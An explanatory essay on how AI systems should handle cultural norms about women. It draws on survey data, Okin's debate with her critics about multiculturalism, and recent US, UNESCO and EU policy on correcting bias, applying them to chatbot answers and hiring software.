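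The UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* describes the CARE principles as a complement to the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The two sets can conflict, because a public knowledge base is easier to check and correct, but a community may not want outsiders to read about a ceremony at all. An entry could then record that a bundle of sage is sacred and leave out how people use it.

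Keeping cultural knowledge in a separate store also gives a community more control than training a model on it. If the community withdraws its consent, an editor can delete an entry from the store the same day. Removing the same knowledge from a trained model is much harder, and users may have copied the model by then. The principles are not laws, so they are enforceable only if a developer writes them into a contract or licence. They also recognise the authority of a people as a whole, but do not specify who speaks for it or whether women have an equal part in deciding.

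### Reporting a norm, respecting it and applying it

The World Values Survey asks whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. In its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, majorities agreed in Egypt, Jordan and Pakistan, among other countries, while few people did in Sweden or the United States. The Pew Research Center asked nearly 30,000 Indian adults a similar question in 2019 and 2020, and 80% agreed, but about 80% also said it was very important for women to have the same rights as men. At least 60% must therefore have given both answers, so neither answer alone fairly summarizes what Indians think about women's rights.

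A system could use the first of these findings in three ways:

| Use | Request | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the view | A student asks what Indians think about men's right to scarce jobs | Gives the 80% figure, its date and the share who did not agree |
| Respects people who hold it | A woman asks how to tell her parents-in-law that she has accepted a job | Takes their likely objections seriously and helps her word the news |
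| Applies it | An employer asks for a shortlist | Gives men extra points |

Reporting the view requires accurate figures, which models do not reliably have. On the survey's questions about social values, norms and stereotypes, the models Pothugunta and Lalor tested matched people's consensus answer only 61% of the time in ethnically diverse countries and 63% in less diverse ones. A system should therefore look the figure up. Respecting people who hold the view requires tact, and also not assuming that the woman, or even her parents-in-law, share the majority's opinion.

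Applying a majority's view harms people who never agreed to it. Suppose 100 men and 100 equally qualified women apply for 100 jobs. Choosing at random would give about half the jobs to women. If the software breaks ties using a majority opinion that favors men, women get none. A country's laws are as much a part of its public life as its survey answers. Sex discrimination in hiring is illegal in the United States and the European Union, and India's constitution forbids it in public employment.

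A high score for cultural alignment doesn't show whether a model only describes a culture's opinions or also acts on them. A model fine-tuned on survey answers that say men have more right to a job than women learns to agree, and it might then favor men when it shortlists applicants. A developer could test for this by naming the country in the prompt and giving the model résumés that are identical except for a man's or a woman's name.

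### Okin's argument

Political philosophers have long debated the conflict between respect for cultures and equality for women. Susan Moller Okin's 1997 essay "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" set off much of the debate. She used "multiculturalism" to mean special rights that protect a minority's way of life within a country, such as exemptions from general laws.

Okin (1998) argues in *Feminism and Multiculturalism* that protecting a culture's practices affects women more than men, because cultures are much concerned with marriage, children, inheritance and the home, and women spend more of their lives on these. She adds that most cultures have the control of women by men as one of their main aims, and that people pass this on to children at home, where outsiders seldom see it.

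Okin's main opponent was Will Kymlicka, who defends group rights because a secure culture gives people self-respect and meaningful choices. He would deny most such rights to groups that openly discriminate against women. Okin replied that virtually no culture, majority or minority, would pass this test if it also covered discrimination in private life. She argued that a girl's self-respect depends at least as much on her place within her culture as on the culture's survival. She concluded that women in a minority culture more patriarchal than the majority around it might be better off if their culture gradually died out or, preferably, changed to support their equality.

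Okin used divorce law as one example in a 2001 talk, *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, which had the same title as her essay. She described a 73-year-old Muslim woman in India whose husband, a successful lawyer, had divorced her after 40 years. The Supreme Court ordered him to support her, but after protests from Muslims the government passed a law in 1986 to overturn the ruling. In 2024 the court confirmed that divorced Muslim women can claim maintenance under India's general law. Okin also pointed out that many countries had cited culture or religion to exempt themselves from parts of the UN treaty on discrimination against women, while none had done so for the treaty on racial discrimination.

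### The replies to Okin

In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh agrees that forced marriage and the cutting of girls' genitals are wrong on any moral view, but thinks Okin's extreme examples make judging other cultures look too easy. Some societies treat young women as inferior but revere older ones. Some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands chose to wear a headscarf, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys how they wanted to be treated. Parekh would demand only respect for certain basic rights, because a community under constant attack is likely to unite in its own defense.

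He also finds it patronising to call women who defend their position victims of indoctrination, though he concedes they often are. In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin answers that this is why anyone considering group rights should talk to a group's women separately from its spokesmen, and especially to the young women, because older women may have earned their standing by upholding the rules. She also denies wanting to eliminate cultures, and says she objects only to special rights that guarantee their continuation.

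Bhabha argues in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow* that Okin portrays minorities through crimes such as kidnapping and wife-murder and ignores their own traditions of reform. Feminists in Asia and the Middle East had been arguing about these questions since the 1920s. He also doubts that Western homes are as equal as she implies, since one woman in ten in London had been assaulted by her partner in 1993. His criticism of her examples is fair, but the London figure hardly counts against Okin, who thought that all cultures discriminate against women at home. Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, agrees with Okin that feminism and multiculturalism are in tension but gives precedence to multiculturalism.

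Phillips (2007), in *Multiculturalism without Culture*, finds most of Okin's claims hard to dispute from a feminist point of view, but objects to the sensational newspaper stories and the remark about extinction. Her deeper criticism is that both sides tend to treat people from minorities as if their culture determined what they do, when she thinks it only influences them, as class and gender do. For example, some European governments tried to protect young women from forced marriage by restricting the right of people under 18, 21 or 24 to marry partners from abroad. Such a rule treats all the parents as coercive and all the daughters as submissive.

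Phillips does not conclude that outsiders should stay silent. In a later interview, *A Conversation with Anne Phillips on Multiculturalism* (Phillips, Byrne and colleagues, 2015), she rejects the idea that norms of equality hold only in the culture that produced them. She warns that opponents of immigration use women's rights to attack minorities, but says feminists still have to deal with forced marriage. She would rather see cultures change from within, but thinks women often have to rely on constitutional rights where their leaders resist.

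### What the debate implies for a chatbot

Although Okin and her critics were arguing about rights that states grant to groups, a company that lets religious leaders approve every entry about marriage gives them similar power over what young women read. Okin's advice therefore applies directly to developers, who should ask women separately from men, and younger women separately from older ones, and record the results for each group. Otherwise, developers who see 70% agreement on an entry won't know if it was 90% among men and 50% among women.

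Suppose a 19-year-old in Birmingham tells a chatbot that her parents have found her a husband in Pakistan. On Okin's argument, the chatbot should tell her that she has a legal right to refuse, and not leave her with only the elders' account of her duty. Phillips's argument is a reason not to assume that her parents are forcing her, and Parekh's is a reason not to lecture her if she is pleased. Bhabha's is a reason to draw on what Pakistani and British Asian women have written about such marriages. A good answer can do all of this by asking her what she wants and mentioning where she can get confidential help.

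Hiring leaves less room for compromise, because a woman either gets the interview or doesn't. Equal consideration for a job probably belongs among Parekh's basic rights, and it is one of the constitutional protections that Phillips relies on. Even a strong defence of toleration concerns how a community runs its own life, and is hard to extend to an employer who screens applications from the general public.

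### Are corrections themselves a bias?

Governments disagree about whether developers should correct skews. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, which resembles what Google's Gemini app did in 2024. The White House budget office issued detailed instructions in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The order covers federal purchases, so it does not directly bind private employers.

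UNESCO takes nearly the opposite position. Its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 member states adopted in November 2021, asks governments to identify gender stereotypes in AI systems and actively redress them. It also encourages them to use AI to preserve cultural heritage and endangered languages. The recommendation is not binding, and the United States was not a UNESCO member when it was adopted. The United States rejoined in 2023, then announced the day before the order on woke AI that it would leave again. It is due to leave at the end of December 2026.

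The EU's AI Act is binding. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants, to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must also suit the place and setting in which people will use the system, so a developer can't assume that American résumés will do for Portugal. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

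Much of the dispute is about what standard to judge a system's output against. Giving identical résumés the same score is hard to call ideological. But showing equal numbers of women and men in pictures of electricians reflects a view of what the share should be, and people can reasonably disagree with that view. A correction can also go too far, as happened when researchers told models to favour women.

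The American order allows developers to build in a judgement if the user asks for it or can easily see it. A written entry or a visible instruction is therefore easier to defend under the order than a hidden rewrite of the user's prompt. A company that sells hiring software to both American agencies and European employers would be wise to publish the reference it uses, the gap it found and the size of its correction.
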